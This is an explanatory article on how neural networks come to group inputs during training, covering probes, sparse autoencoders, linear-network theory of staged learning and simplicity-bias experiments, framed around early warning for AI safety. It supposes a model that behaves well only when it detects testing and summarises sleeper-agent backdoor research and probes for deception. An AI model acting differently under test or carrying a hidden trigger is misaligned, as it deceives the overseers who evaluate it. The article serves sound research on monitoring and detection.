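# Tracking how neural networks group inputs during training

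## What it means for a network to treat two inputs as the same

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. Training adjusts those numbers, and the network gradually comes to treat some inputs alike and others differently. Any such division of inputs into sets is a grouping, or partition, though unlike in mathematics, the sets may overlap and an input may belong to one more or less strongly. Groupings form in a partly predictable order. This order interests AI safety researchers because some groupings could affect what a model pursues. For instance, a model that separates tests from real use could behave well only in tests. If such a grouping formed inside a network some time before it changed the network's behaviour, researchers who monitored the inside might get a warning.

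Whether they would depends partly on what "treat alike" means, and people use the phrase for several different things.

### Layers, activations and checkpoints

In *Deep Learning*, Higham and Higham (2018) build a network small enough to describe in full. Its data are ten points on a map, which might be oil drilling sites, some successful and some not. The network takes in a site's two coordinates and passes them through three layers of two, three and two units, the last of which gives the answer. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and squashes the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The network has 23 weights and biases. Below, "weights" means both.

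A layer's activation, or representation, of an input is the list of numbers the layer computes for that input. A drilling site has an activation of two numbers in one layer and three in the next. A list of three numbers is also a point in three-dimensional space, so one can measure the distance between two sites' activations in a given layer. The same geometry applies to language models, whose activations are thousands of numbers long.

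Training needs a score for how wrong the network is. This is the loss. In the drilling example the correct output is (1, 0) for one category and (0, 1) for the other, and the loss is half the squared distance between the network's output and the correct one, averaged over the ten sites. A training step then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

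The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. Large networks train on too much data to use all of it at every step, so each step uses the average loss over a small batch of examples, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can study how groupings change over time by loading old checkpoints and measuring each one as if training had stopped there. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of language models for this kind of work, all trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data that came before it. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists 154 public checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps that double from 1 to 512, and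 then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads.

### Same answer, different activations

Most simply, a network treats two inputs as the same when it gives them the same answer, which groups them by output. Inputs can also be grouped by their activations inside the network. Two inputs then belong together if their activations are close in some layer, or if their activations share some component.

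A network can give two inputs the same label and still represent them differently inside. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and merged the labels in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships shared another. They then trained image classifiers on only the five merged labels. By the end of training, the last-layer activations had formed five tight clumps, one per label, a pattern called neural collapse. But each clump contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. A clustering method with no access to the original labels recovered the ten groups well enough that a simple classifier fitted to them scored over 93% on the ten-class test, about the same as this kind of network scores when trained on all ten labels. The ten-way grouping appeared earlier in training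 than the five-way one, and the smaller clumps were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

The network gave airplanes and dogs the same label but represented them differently in its last layer. No simple visual property covers both, so the network probably has to recognise each before it can give them a common label. Anyone who looked only at the labels it gave would have missed this difference.

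### A number for how separate two groups are

To follow a grouping across checkpoints one needs a number. A convenient one comes from Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, who call it the class-distance normalized variance. It will go by the name of within-class variability ratio here. For two classes A and B,

ratio = (variance of A + variance of B) / (2 × squared distance between their means)

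where the variance of a class is the average squared distance of its points from their mean. Suppose a layer computes just one number per input. At an early checkpoint the two inputs in A have activations 1 and 3, and the two in B have 2 and 4. The means are 2 and 3, each variance is 1, and the ratio is (1 + 1) / (2 × 1²) = 1. The classes interleave. At a later checkpoint A sits at 1.0 and 1.2, and B at 4.0 and 4.2. Each variance is now 0.01 and the means are 3 apart, so the ratio is 0.02 / 18, or about 0.001. Near zero means tight groups that lie far apart.

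Because the ratio divides one squared length by another, multiplying every activation by ten leaves it unchanged, which helps when activations grow during training. But someone has to choose the classes first, so the ratio cannot reveal a grouping that nobody thought of. It can also miss a clean separation. For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is always 0 for class A and always 1 for class B, while the second has a variance of 100 in both classes. The ratio is 200 / 2 = 100, which suggests that the classes are poorly separated, even though the first number is always enough to distinguish them.

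### Linear probes

A linear probe would find that first number. It is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The experimenter freezes the network, collects activations for labelled inputs, fits the probe's weights on some of them and tests the probe on the rest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an early influential example. They fitted probes layer by layer to see where information became easy to extract.

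Probes can mislead whether they succeed or fail. A linear probe can miss a distinction that the network does encode, if the encoding is a curved arrangement that no weighted sum picks out. The same survey describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

A probe's success also needs checking, because activations contain so many numbers that a classifier can fit meaningless labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, recommends a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed, which is to fit the same probe to random labels and count only the accuracy above that. Studies of training need further baselines, because a network with random weights still passes along much of its input. *Learning to Read Out* (He,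 Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also fits probes at step 0, before any training, and to the prompt's tokens alone. Without such a baseline, researchers can mistakenly date the formation of a grouping that was already in the input.

### Features as overlapping groups

A probe tests for a concept that a researcher has chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is a feature that is active on some inputs and inactive on most. The list can contain many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Many researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models.

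Each feature groups together the inputs on which it is active. These groups overlap, and He and colleagues point out that one token can belong to several. The word "keys" might be in both a group of plurals and a group of household objects. Overlapping groups describe a language model more naturally than separate clumps do, so a grouping here need not be a strict partition. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, uses one shared list of features for several checkpoints, so a researcher can follow a single feature through training.

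Individual features deserve some suspicion. Running the method twice from different random starts produces partly different lists of features, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role.

### Similarity as the network itself measures it

Distances between activations depend on which layer one picks, and comparing outputs has its own problem: two inputs can get the same output for different reasons. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, propose a measure that avoids both choices. Take a small training step that changes the output for one input, and see how far the output for the other input moves. If the two always move together, the network cannot tell them apart. For a network with a single output f, the measure is

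similarity(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x′)‖)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much each weight affects the output for x. The result lies between −1 and 1.

A network can give two inputs the same output without treating them as the same. For example, let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with both weights at 1 and the bias b at 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 1. Their gradients with respect to (w₁, w₂, b) are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so their similarity is 1/2. A training step that raises the output for one input therefore raises it for the other by half as much, entirely through the shared bias. Charpiat and colleagues prove that, for standard networks, a similarity of exactly 1 does guarantee equal outputs.

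This measure also shows that groupings affect later training. Charpiat and colleagues trained a network to align satellite images with maps. Although the training examples were badly aligned, the typical error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute this to label errors averaging out across similar inputs.

### Readable, used, expressed

People often say that a network "has" a concept, or "knows" something. Three separate claims hide in that, and each needs its own tool.

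| Claim | Tool | What the tool leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable: an observer can recover the distinction from the activations | Probe | Whether anything later in the network depends on it |
| Used: the network's output depends on the distinction | Ablation, which removes the distinction and reruns the network | After no change: whether a second copy of the information did the work |
| Expressed: the distinction shows in behaviour | Test prompt | What the model does on prompts nobody tried, and why |

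Ablation with a linear probe removes the activation's component along the probe's direction. For an activation h and a direction w, this leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), whose dot product with w is 0. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activation. Patching is similar, but replaces the component with the corresponding one from another input.

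The features that a probe relies on can differ from those that drive a network's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a published probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, while the prompt told the model to answer deceptively. They ranked sparse features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly they moved the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists. Ablating features from both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating equally large sets that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and random features 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller (12% against 8.5%), so the ordering seems more reliable than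 the size of the gap.

Part of the problem is how people fit probes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights can decode a variable well even when their directions have little to do with how the network computes. Adding a penalty, and choosing its strength by intervention, gave directions largely faithful to the network's computation.

A network can also use a distinction that probes have trouble detecting. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could recover the count only weakly from the middle-layer activations of image patches containing objects, yet swapping those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could recover the count clearly from the same patches, but swapping their activations had little effect. Someone using only probes to track training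 would therefore have focused on the final layer instead of the middle layers, where these patches affected the answer.

For early warning, the most important gap is between what a probe can read from a network's activations and what the network expresses in its output. He et al. tested Pythia's 6.9-billion-weight model on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". At step 512, less than half a percent of the way through training, a probe on the last activation told singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly, but the model's output favored the correct verb form only at chance. The output lags because training must also shape the readout, the final matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. Early on, the difference between the readout's entries for "is" and "are" does not yet point along the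 direction that separates singular from plural.

Such gaps can persist after training. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three trained language models about 1,700 factual questions and fitted a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe ranked answers better than any score based on the models' own output probabilities, by 40% on average, with margins from 14% to 57% depending on the model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, but the result shows only that a probe can read the information, not whether the models use it.

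### Goal-relevant concepts and lead time

Most groupings, such as singular and plural, carry no obvious risk. A goal-relevant concept is a distinction that could affect what a model pursues. One example is whether the model is being tested or deployed for real work. Another is whether a statement is true or false, since a model has to track this to deceive on purpose.

Probes can detect such distinctions in finished models. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023. The probe was the difference between the average activations for "yes" and for "no" after a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly (a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance),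 although none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of prompt lay so far apart that many directions would have worked. If so, detection is easier, but the probe's success is weaker evidence that its direction represents danger. Measuring a finished model also does not show when the separation formed.

Timing needs one more definition. Lead time is the number of training steps by which an internal signal precedes the behavioural change it is meant to announce:

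lead time = step at which the behaviour changes − step at which the signal appears

A positive value means that the signal appeared before the behaviour and gave advance warning, zero means that they appeared together, and a negative value means that the behaviour came first. Both dates depend on the chosen threshold and on how often checkpoints were saved. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a signal first seen at step 5,000 and a behaviour first seen at step 6,000 could be almost simultaneous or nearly 2,000 steps apart.

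Lead time also depends on the training recipe. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, and tested them on how common the next token would be. The slower the readout learned, the larger the early gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed. The gap closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 in the other runs. They ran each setting once, on models of 31 million weights, so the exact numbers may not generalize. But a lead time measured in one training run need not hold in another, even for the same concept.

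For each kind of evidence, the question is therefore whether the internal grouping formed before, with or after the behaviour that depends on it, and by how many training steps. A probe can date the grouping and a set of test prompts can date the behaviour, but only an intervention such as ablation can show that the behaviour depends on the grouping.

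## Theory: why broad distinctions form before fine ones

Researchers can calculate exactly when each grouping forms in one simple kind of network, the linear network. It omits the squashing step that ordinary units apply, so its output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. Even so, when Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training equations for linear networks with several layers in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), they found long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, much as in simulations of ordinary networks. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), they used the solution to explain why children generally learn broad categories before finer ones. An ordinary network in an earlier simulation had learned in the same order, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees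 from flowers, and only then individual items.

### Splits and the properties that go with them

Their running example has four items. The network receives an item and has to predict its properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property of all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
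| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This grid is the input-output correlation matrix, apart from a constant factor. Each entry measures how strongly an item and a property occur together, averaged over the training data. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this matrix is the only feature of the data that affects how the weights change.

Singular value decomposition, a standard operation, breaks the matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a way of splitting the items with the properties that go with the split, and has a strength s, its singular value. The animal–plant mode puts canary and salmon on one side and oak and rose on the other. Moving goes with the animal side and roots with the plant side. Flying, swimming, bark and petals belong to this mode more weakly, since each holds for only one item. For the grid above, the animal–plant mode has a strength of √3 (about 1.7).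 The canary–salmon mode (flying against swimming) and the oak–rose mode (bark against petals) each have a strength of 1. Another mode, with a strength of √7 (about 2.6), puts all four items on the same side and represents what they have in common.

The animal–plant split is stronger because it involves more items and more properties. This is usually true of broad categories, but not always. If canary and salmon each had five more properties that no other item shared, the split between them would become stronger than the one between animals and plants. Similarly, Saxe and colleagues point out that when middle-level categories such as "bird" differ sharply from one another, they can have larger singular values than the broad categories above them, and the network then learns them first.

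### How a mode grows

A network with two layers of weights has to pass each mode through both. Call the mode's strength in the first layer c and in the second d, so that the whole network has it at strength a = cd. Training should bring a up to s. Gradient descent changes the two layers according to

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)  and  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where the learning rate and the number of examples determine the time constant τ. Each layer's rate of change contains the other layer's strength, because the error signal for one layer passes through the other. When both layers start with the same small strength, the two equations combine into

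τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a makes the mode grow slowly while it is weak. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

Here a₀ is the starting strength. Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half-learned the mode:

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

For a mode with s = 3 and a₀ = 0.001, the logarithm of 2.999/0.001 is about 8.0, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives a time of 1.3τ. The table lists the times for three such modes, in units of τ, alongside those for a shallow network, which has a single layer of weights.

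| Strength s | Half-learned, two layers | Time from 10% to 90%, two layers | Half-learned, one layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

When the two-layer network has half-learned the mode of strength 3, the mode of strength 1 is at 1.4% of its target and the weakest is below 1%.

Each split seems to appear suddenly because growth from a small start is exponential. On the plateau, a mode's strength grows by the same factor in every unit of time, but growth from 0.001 to 0.01 makes no visible difference to the output. Smaller starting weights make the split look even more sudden. If a₀ were a thousand times smaller, the network would half-learn the mode of strength 1 at time 6.9 instead of 3.5, but the climb from 10% to 90% would still take 2.2 units of time. Saxe and colleagues show that as the starting strength approaches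 zero, so does the transition's share of the total training time.

A shallow network does not show this pattern. It has no other layer for the error signal to pass through, so the equation for its mode strength b is τ db/dt = s − b. Every mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap per unit of time, so all of them are half-learned at about 0.7τ. Both networks can compute the same functions, so the staging must come from how the deeper one learns.

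### The hidden layer in the meantime

The activations of the network's middle layer, the hidden layer, show the grouping directly. Along each mode, an item's activation is √a times its position on that mode's split. Canary and salmon have the same position on the animal–plant split, so they differ only along the canary–salmon mode. Until that mode grows, the hidden layer represents them almost identically, and the network gives them almost the same properties. One cluster divides into two and each of those divides again, a sequence that Saxe and colleagues call progressive differentiation.

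While a network treats two items alike, it can wrongly attribute one item's properties to the other. If the modes arrive cleanly one after another, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly first rises to 1/4, since one of the four items flies. It rises to 1/2 when the network separates animals from plants, since one of the two animals flies, and falls to 0 only when the canary–salmon mode arrives. This happens even though no training example shows a flying salmon and the total error never increases. Shallow networks do not make this mistake, because each of their predictions moves steadily toward its final value.

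The formulas also imply that the internal grouping develops modestly ahead of the behaviour. Both depend on the same growing quantity, a, but the output is proportional to a and the hidden separation to √a. When a split has 1% of its final effect on the output, the hidden separation is therefore already at 10% of its final size. For the mode of strength 0.5, the hidden separation reaches half its final size about 1.1τ before the output does, out of a total of 6.2τ. Part of this lead comes from using half as the threshold for both.

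Without a baseline at step 0, a linear probe would give the wrong time for this grouping. In Saxe and colleagues' simulation of the four-item example, which had 16 hidden units, random starting weights already gave canary and salmon different activations. Training increases this separation and, with it, the effect on the output.

Saxe and colleagues went beyond a hand-made grid by generating data from a family tree. Each property starts at the root as present or absent and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so close relatives share most of their properties. They prove that the modes of this data match the levels of the tree and that finer levels always have smaller singular values. The time to learn a level is roughly proportional to √(M/Δ), where M is the number of nodes at that level and Δ is the extra similarity that items gain by sharing an ancestor there. If every node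 has four branches and Δ is the same at every level, each finer level takes about twice as long to learn as the one above it.

This order unfolds over training time and is easy to confuse with an order across layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied trained linear networks in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*. Under assumptions about the data and the final weights, they prove that each successive layer shrinks the spread within classes by a roughly constant factor.

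### From saddle to saddle

Most work on how much of this holds for nonlinear networks starts from the geometry of the loss. In the equations above, if c and d are both exactly 0, neither ever changes, even though larger values would lower the loss. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. A network whose weights start near zero stays near this point for a while, escapes by learning its strongest mode, and slows down again near another saddle point, where it has learned only that mode. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

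Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a general account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A wide network can behave exactly like a narrower one, for example when two of its hidden units have identical weights. Gradient descent changes identical units identically, so it never makes them differ on its own. The best solution available to the narrow network typically becomes a saddle of the wide one. Training can then pass through solutions that need one unit, two units and so on. The type of unit depends on the network's design. In image networks, it is a convolutional kernel, a small pattern detector applied across the picture. In attention models, which include language models, it is an attention head, which moves information between positions in the input.

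Zhang and colleagues trace the staging to different causes in two kinds of model. In linear networks it comes from the data, as above, since strong modes outgrow weak ones, while in a simplified attention model it comes from the random starting weights. The equation dv/dt = v² roughly describes the attention case, with larger values growing faster. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Simulations confirmed the difference between the models. Giving all modes the same strength removed every plateau except the initial one in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding heads also shortened them, because the best starting values were then closer together. The end of a plateau in such an attention model therefore can't be predicted from the data alone.

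The stages appear only if the starting weights are small, or at least close to an arrangement in which the network acts like a narrower one. Large random weights generally give a smooth decline instead. Networks whose units use the S-shaped function tanh probably don't go through the full sequence even when they start with small weights. Zhang and colleagues simulated deeper networks that do show stages, but analysed the dynamics only for networks with two layers.

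For deeper networks, the proofs mostly concern the first escape from a saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Along the fastest way out of the starting saddle, the activations in the later layers lie almost on a single line, and they fit it more closely in deeper networks. At that point these layers can do little more than rank inputs along one axis, which is a single graded distinction. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that further distinctions follow, one saddle at a time. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also describes a proof covering all of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

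Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first plateau lasts when the units are smooth. The plateau's length is inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between inputs and output, so the 1/s rule still holds. It also depends on how many layers start small. If those layers start at scale ε, the length grows like ln(1/ε) for two of them, 1/ε for three and 1/ε² for four. At ε = 0.01, these factors are about 5, 100 and 10,000.

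They also show that when the network has a single output, all the parts of the target leave the first saddle together rather than in stages, in proportions that the data fix in advance. This makes sense in terms of modes, since a correlation matrix with one row has only one mode. The theory also requires some direct correlation between input and output, so it does not cover a distinction that shows only in combinations of inputs, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on.

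The theory also assumes that the network is trained by gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses Muon, a newer rule for turning gradients into weight changes, which gives all the directions in an update roughly equal size. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon raises every mode at the same speed. Weak modes finish first because they have a shorter distance to cover, and the time each mode takes is proportional to √s, where s is its strength. Modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5 take times of 1.7, 1 and 0.7 in the rule's own units, so they finish in the reverse of their order under gradient descent. DeepSeek trained its V4 language model with Muon, so the order derived for gradient descent may not apply to current models. The paper's experiments also suggest that Muon changes which features a trained network relies on.

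### Correct sorting while the loss stays flat

A classifier's accuracy can change even during a plateau, when its outputs barely change, because its answer depends only on which output is largest. Outputs of 0.0002 and 0.0001 give the same answer as outputs of 2 and 1. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained classifiers from very small weights and tracked their accuracy. It rose quickly while the loss showed no visible change, then dropped, and recovered only much later. Accuracy was usually lowest at about the time the loss began to fall.

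A proof for two-layer linear networks shows why answers that depend on finer splits can start out right, go wrong and then recover. When the two layers start with independent random weights, the average strength of a mode with target strength s is proportional to sinh(2st/τ) early in training, where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. For small x, sinh x is nearly equal to x, so at first every mode grows in proportion to its target. With target strengths of 3, 1 and 0.5, the modes are in the ratio 6.1 : 2 : 1 at t = 0.05τ, close to the target ratio of 6 : 2 : 1. The output is then nearly a scaled-down copy of the final solution and ranks the classes in the same order. By t = τ, growth is close to exponential for the strongest mode, and the ratio is 172 : 3 : 1. The strongest mode now dominates the output, so answers that depend on finer splits go wrong until the weaker modes catch up. The equation for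 a leaves out the early proportional stage because it assumes that the two layers start out matched.

In the most extreme case, the network learns a lookup table that assigns each symbol a random symbol. Some outputs belong to several inputs and some to only one, and the strength of each mode is the square root of the number of inputs that share its output. Gusev and colleagues prove that, for vanishingly small starting weights and ever larger networks, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0 and returns to 100%. The network's outputs and the change in its loss stay vanishingly small through the first rise and the fall. If no two symbols share an output, all the modes are equally strong and accuracy never drops. It also never drops in a one-layer network, as long as the final solution is perfect. This again suggests that the drop comes from depth combined with unequal modes.

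The proofs cover only wide linear networks, because in narrower ones random noise in the starting weights hides the miniature. But Gusev and colleagues also saw the dip, on both training and test images, in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and in convolutional networks trained on small photographs. The dip shrank or disappeared when the starting weights were larger. It is unclear how often it occurs when large models are trained.

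Groupings can change while the loss curve is flat. If a researcher waits for the loss to move before saving checkpoints, the first checkpoint could fall near the bottom of the dip, and the researcher would date the grouping to its recovery and miss its first appearance. Saving checkpoints from the first steps, as in the Pythia suite, avoids this, and so does recording the network's top choices along with its loss. Even when the top choice is correct at this stage, a model that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities would act almost at random, because its scores are nearly equal.

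The loss is also a poor guide to what the network has learned, even when it changes. In the linear theory, learning a mode of strength s lowers the squared error by s²/2. Modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5 lower it by 4.5, 0.5 and 0.125, so the weakest split accounts for only about 2% of the total drop.

### A rare but important distinction

The correlation matrix is an average over training examples, so a distinction that matters in one example in a thousand adds a thousandth as much to it as an equally strong distinction that matters in every example. A distinction's importance to people does not affect this average. Rare distinctions therefore tend to be weak modes, which the network learns late under gradient descent.

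A mode with s = 0.05 and the same starting strength of 0.001 reaches half its target at about 39τ, compared with 1.3τ for the mode of strength 3. It also rises slowly, from a tenth of its target at 17τ to nine tenths at 61τ. Learning it lowers the loss by 0.00125, about 0.025% of the reduction from the three stronger modes combined.

Some categories never arrive. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties, hidden in noisy data with N_o items and N_f properties. Whether a linear network recovers it depends on a single number, which they call coherence:

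C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

Here p is the chance that a member has one of the category's properties, and q is the chance of any property elsewhere. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, and p and q chosen so that the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items with 40 shared properties has C = 1.26, so the network learns it. If the category has only 20 items, C is 0.63 and the network does not learn it. A small category can still be learned if p and q differ enough. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the first factor is about 7, and 20 items with only 10 shared properties are enough.

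The distinction between being tested and being deployed could be of this kind, if few training documents depend on it. The formulas hold for linear networks that start with no knowledge. They do not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. For the pretraining of a language model, they support a guess that the model would learn this distinction after the broad ones, but they don't predict when. Until it learned the distinction, the model would apply whatever it had learned about one situation to the other, just as the network briefly predicts that salmon fly. A monitor already tracking the right direction would have a long time to detect the distinction as it grew, but one that tracked only the total loss would probably miss it.

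## Controlled experiments: which distinctions networks pick up first

The linear theory gives the order in which distinctions form in networks simple enough to solve. To see whether ordinary networks follow a similar order, researchers train them on data where the available distinctions and the difficulty of each are known. Most of these experiments have found a simplicity bias, meaning that networks learn simple distinctions before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. The difference matters for early warning because a distinction that forms late can still be caught as it forms, while one displaced by a simpler distinction may never form.

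### How much a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's performance early in training a linear classifier could account for. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch training method.) They trained networks on four two-class tasks, such as telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 or animals from objects, and found the training step at which each network first matched the best linear classifier's performance.

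Two classifiers can score equally well and still get different inputs right, so the comparison has to use their individual answers. If F is the network's answer, L the linear classifier's and Y the correct label, then

explained share = (I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)) / I(F;Y)

I(F;Y) is the number of bits of information that the network's answer gives about the label. I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits it adds when the linear classifier's answer is already known. If the network and the classifier always agree, the share is 1. If each is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the network's answer gives 0.189 bits alone and adds 0.143 bits to the classifier's, so the share is about 0.24.

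The share was between 0.74 and 0.80 on the four tasks. It was between 0.02 and 0.52 for an artificial classifier that was as accurate as the linear one but made its mistakes at random. The gap is smallest for digits (0.79 against 0.52), because two accurate classifiers often agree whatever they rely on. On one task, where many linear classifiers did about equally well, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted theirs to the network's own answers, which makes agreement more likely.

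The networks later outperformed the linear classifier, but the amount of their performance that it explained stayed level, even after they had fitted all their training examples. They therefore seem to have kept the first distinction as they learned later ones. Small networks with two, four and six layers explained the early performance of an 18-layer network in a similar way, though the stages were less distinct for the larger ones.

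These findings are about networks' answers on ordinary test inputs. In a toy example, Nakkiran and colleagues found that a network could agree closely with a linear classifier on the data even though its decision boundary was very crooked away from the data.

### Data that match only the simple statistics

Another way to rank distinctions is by the statistics a network needs to draw them. For a class of photographs, the simplest is the mean, the average colour at each pixel. The next simplest is the covariance, which records how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once and capture much of what makes a picture look like a truck.

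In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that classifiers use lower-order statistics of their inputs before higher-order ones, which they call the distributional simplicity bias. They trained copies of one image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and on three imitations of it. The crudest imitation matched only the mean and covariance of each class, and looked like coloured noise. The other two came from image generators of increasing quality. When tested on real photographs, the copy trained on the crudest imitation performed about as well as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 training steps. The other two did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

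A network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, learned faster but in the same order. This matters because the proofs of staged learning mostly assume small starting weights, and this network's were large and strongly correlated.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, turned the experiment round. They trained networks on real data only and used artificial data to test the checkpoints. If a checkpoint relies only on means and covariances, it should pass two tests:

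- **Deletion.** Generate images that have the mean and covariance of, say, the truck class but are otherwise as random as possible. The checkpoint should still call them trucks, even though people see only noise.
- **Grafting.** Take real photographs of one class and change them as little as possible so that, as a set, they have the mean and covariance of another class. The checkpoint should now give the second class as its answer.

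Deletion tests whether the simple statistics are enough for the network to classify an image, while grafting tests whether the network classifies by them even when the rest of the image matches a different class. In one example that alters only the distribution of each pixel's values, a Pekinese dog edited towards the goldfish class has reddish fur but is still clearly a dog.

Early checkpoints largely passed both tests. One family of networks assigned over 40% of the grafted images to the new class at about step 1,000. Chance is 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score well below that. Accuracy peaked earlier on random images that matched only first-order statistics than on those that also matched the covariance. Later in training, the networks stopped treating either kind of image as real, and their accuracy often fell below chance. Network size made little difference.

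Belrose and colleagues prove that, for text, the counterpart of these statistics is how often each token, pair of tokens or longer sequence occurs. They generated nonsense text in which single tokens or pairs occur as often as in real text, and measured how well the Pythia checkpoints predicted it. The loss on this text reached a first low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell even lower. By then the models were probably predicting the text by picking up its pattern as they read. In the 12-billion-weight model, the loss fell over the course of a passage at late checkpoints but not at early ones. Two checkpoints can therefore get similar scores on the same test for different reasons.

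*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that the bias seen in classifiers and language models also appears in networks that generate images by removing noise. Such a network began to do better on real images than on imitations with the same pairwise statistics only after about 1,000 training steps.

The claim that networks learn simple distinctions first predicts little unless "simple" is defined, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several definitions that are not equivalent. Refinetti and colleagues give an example in which two definitions disagree. They trained a single unit whose boundary is always a straight line, so its function never became more complex, but the direction of the line depended first on the class means, then on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics. In text, single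 tokens are both simpler and more frequent than any particular pair, so it is hard to tell from experiments on natural text whether networks learn them first because of their simplicity or their frequency.

### Rich and lazy training

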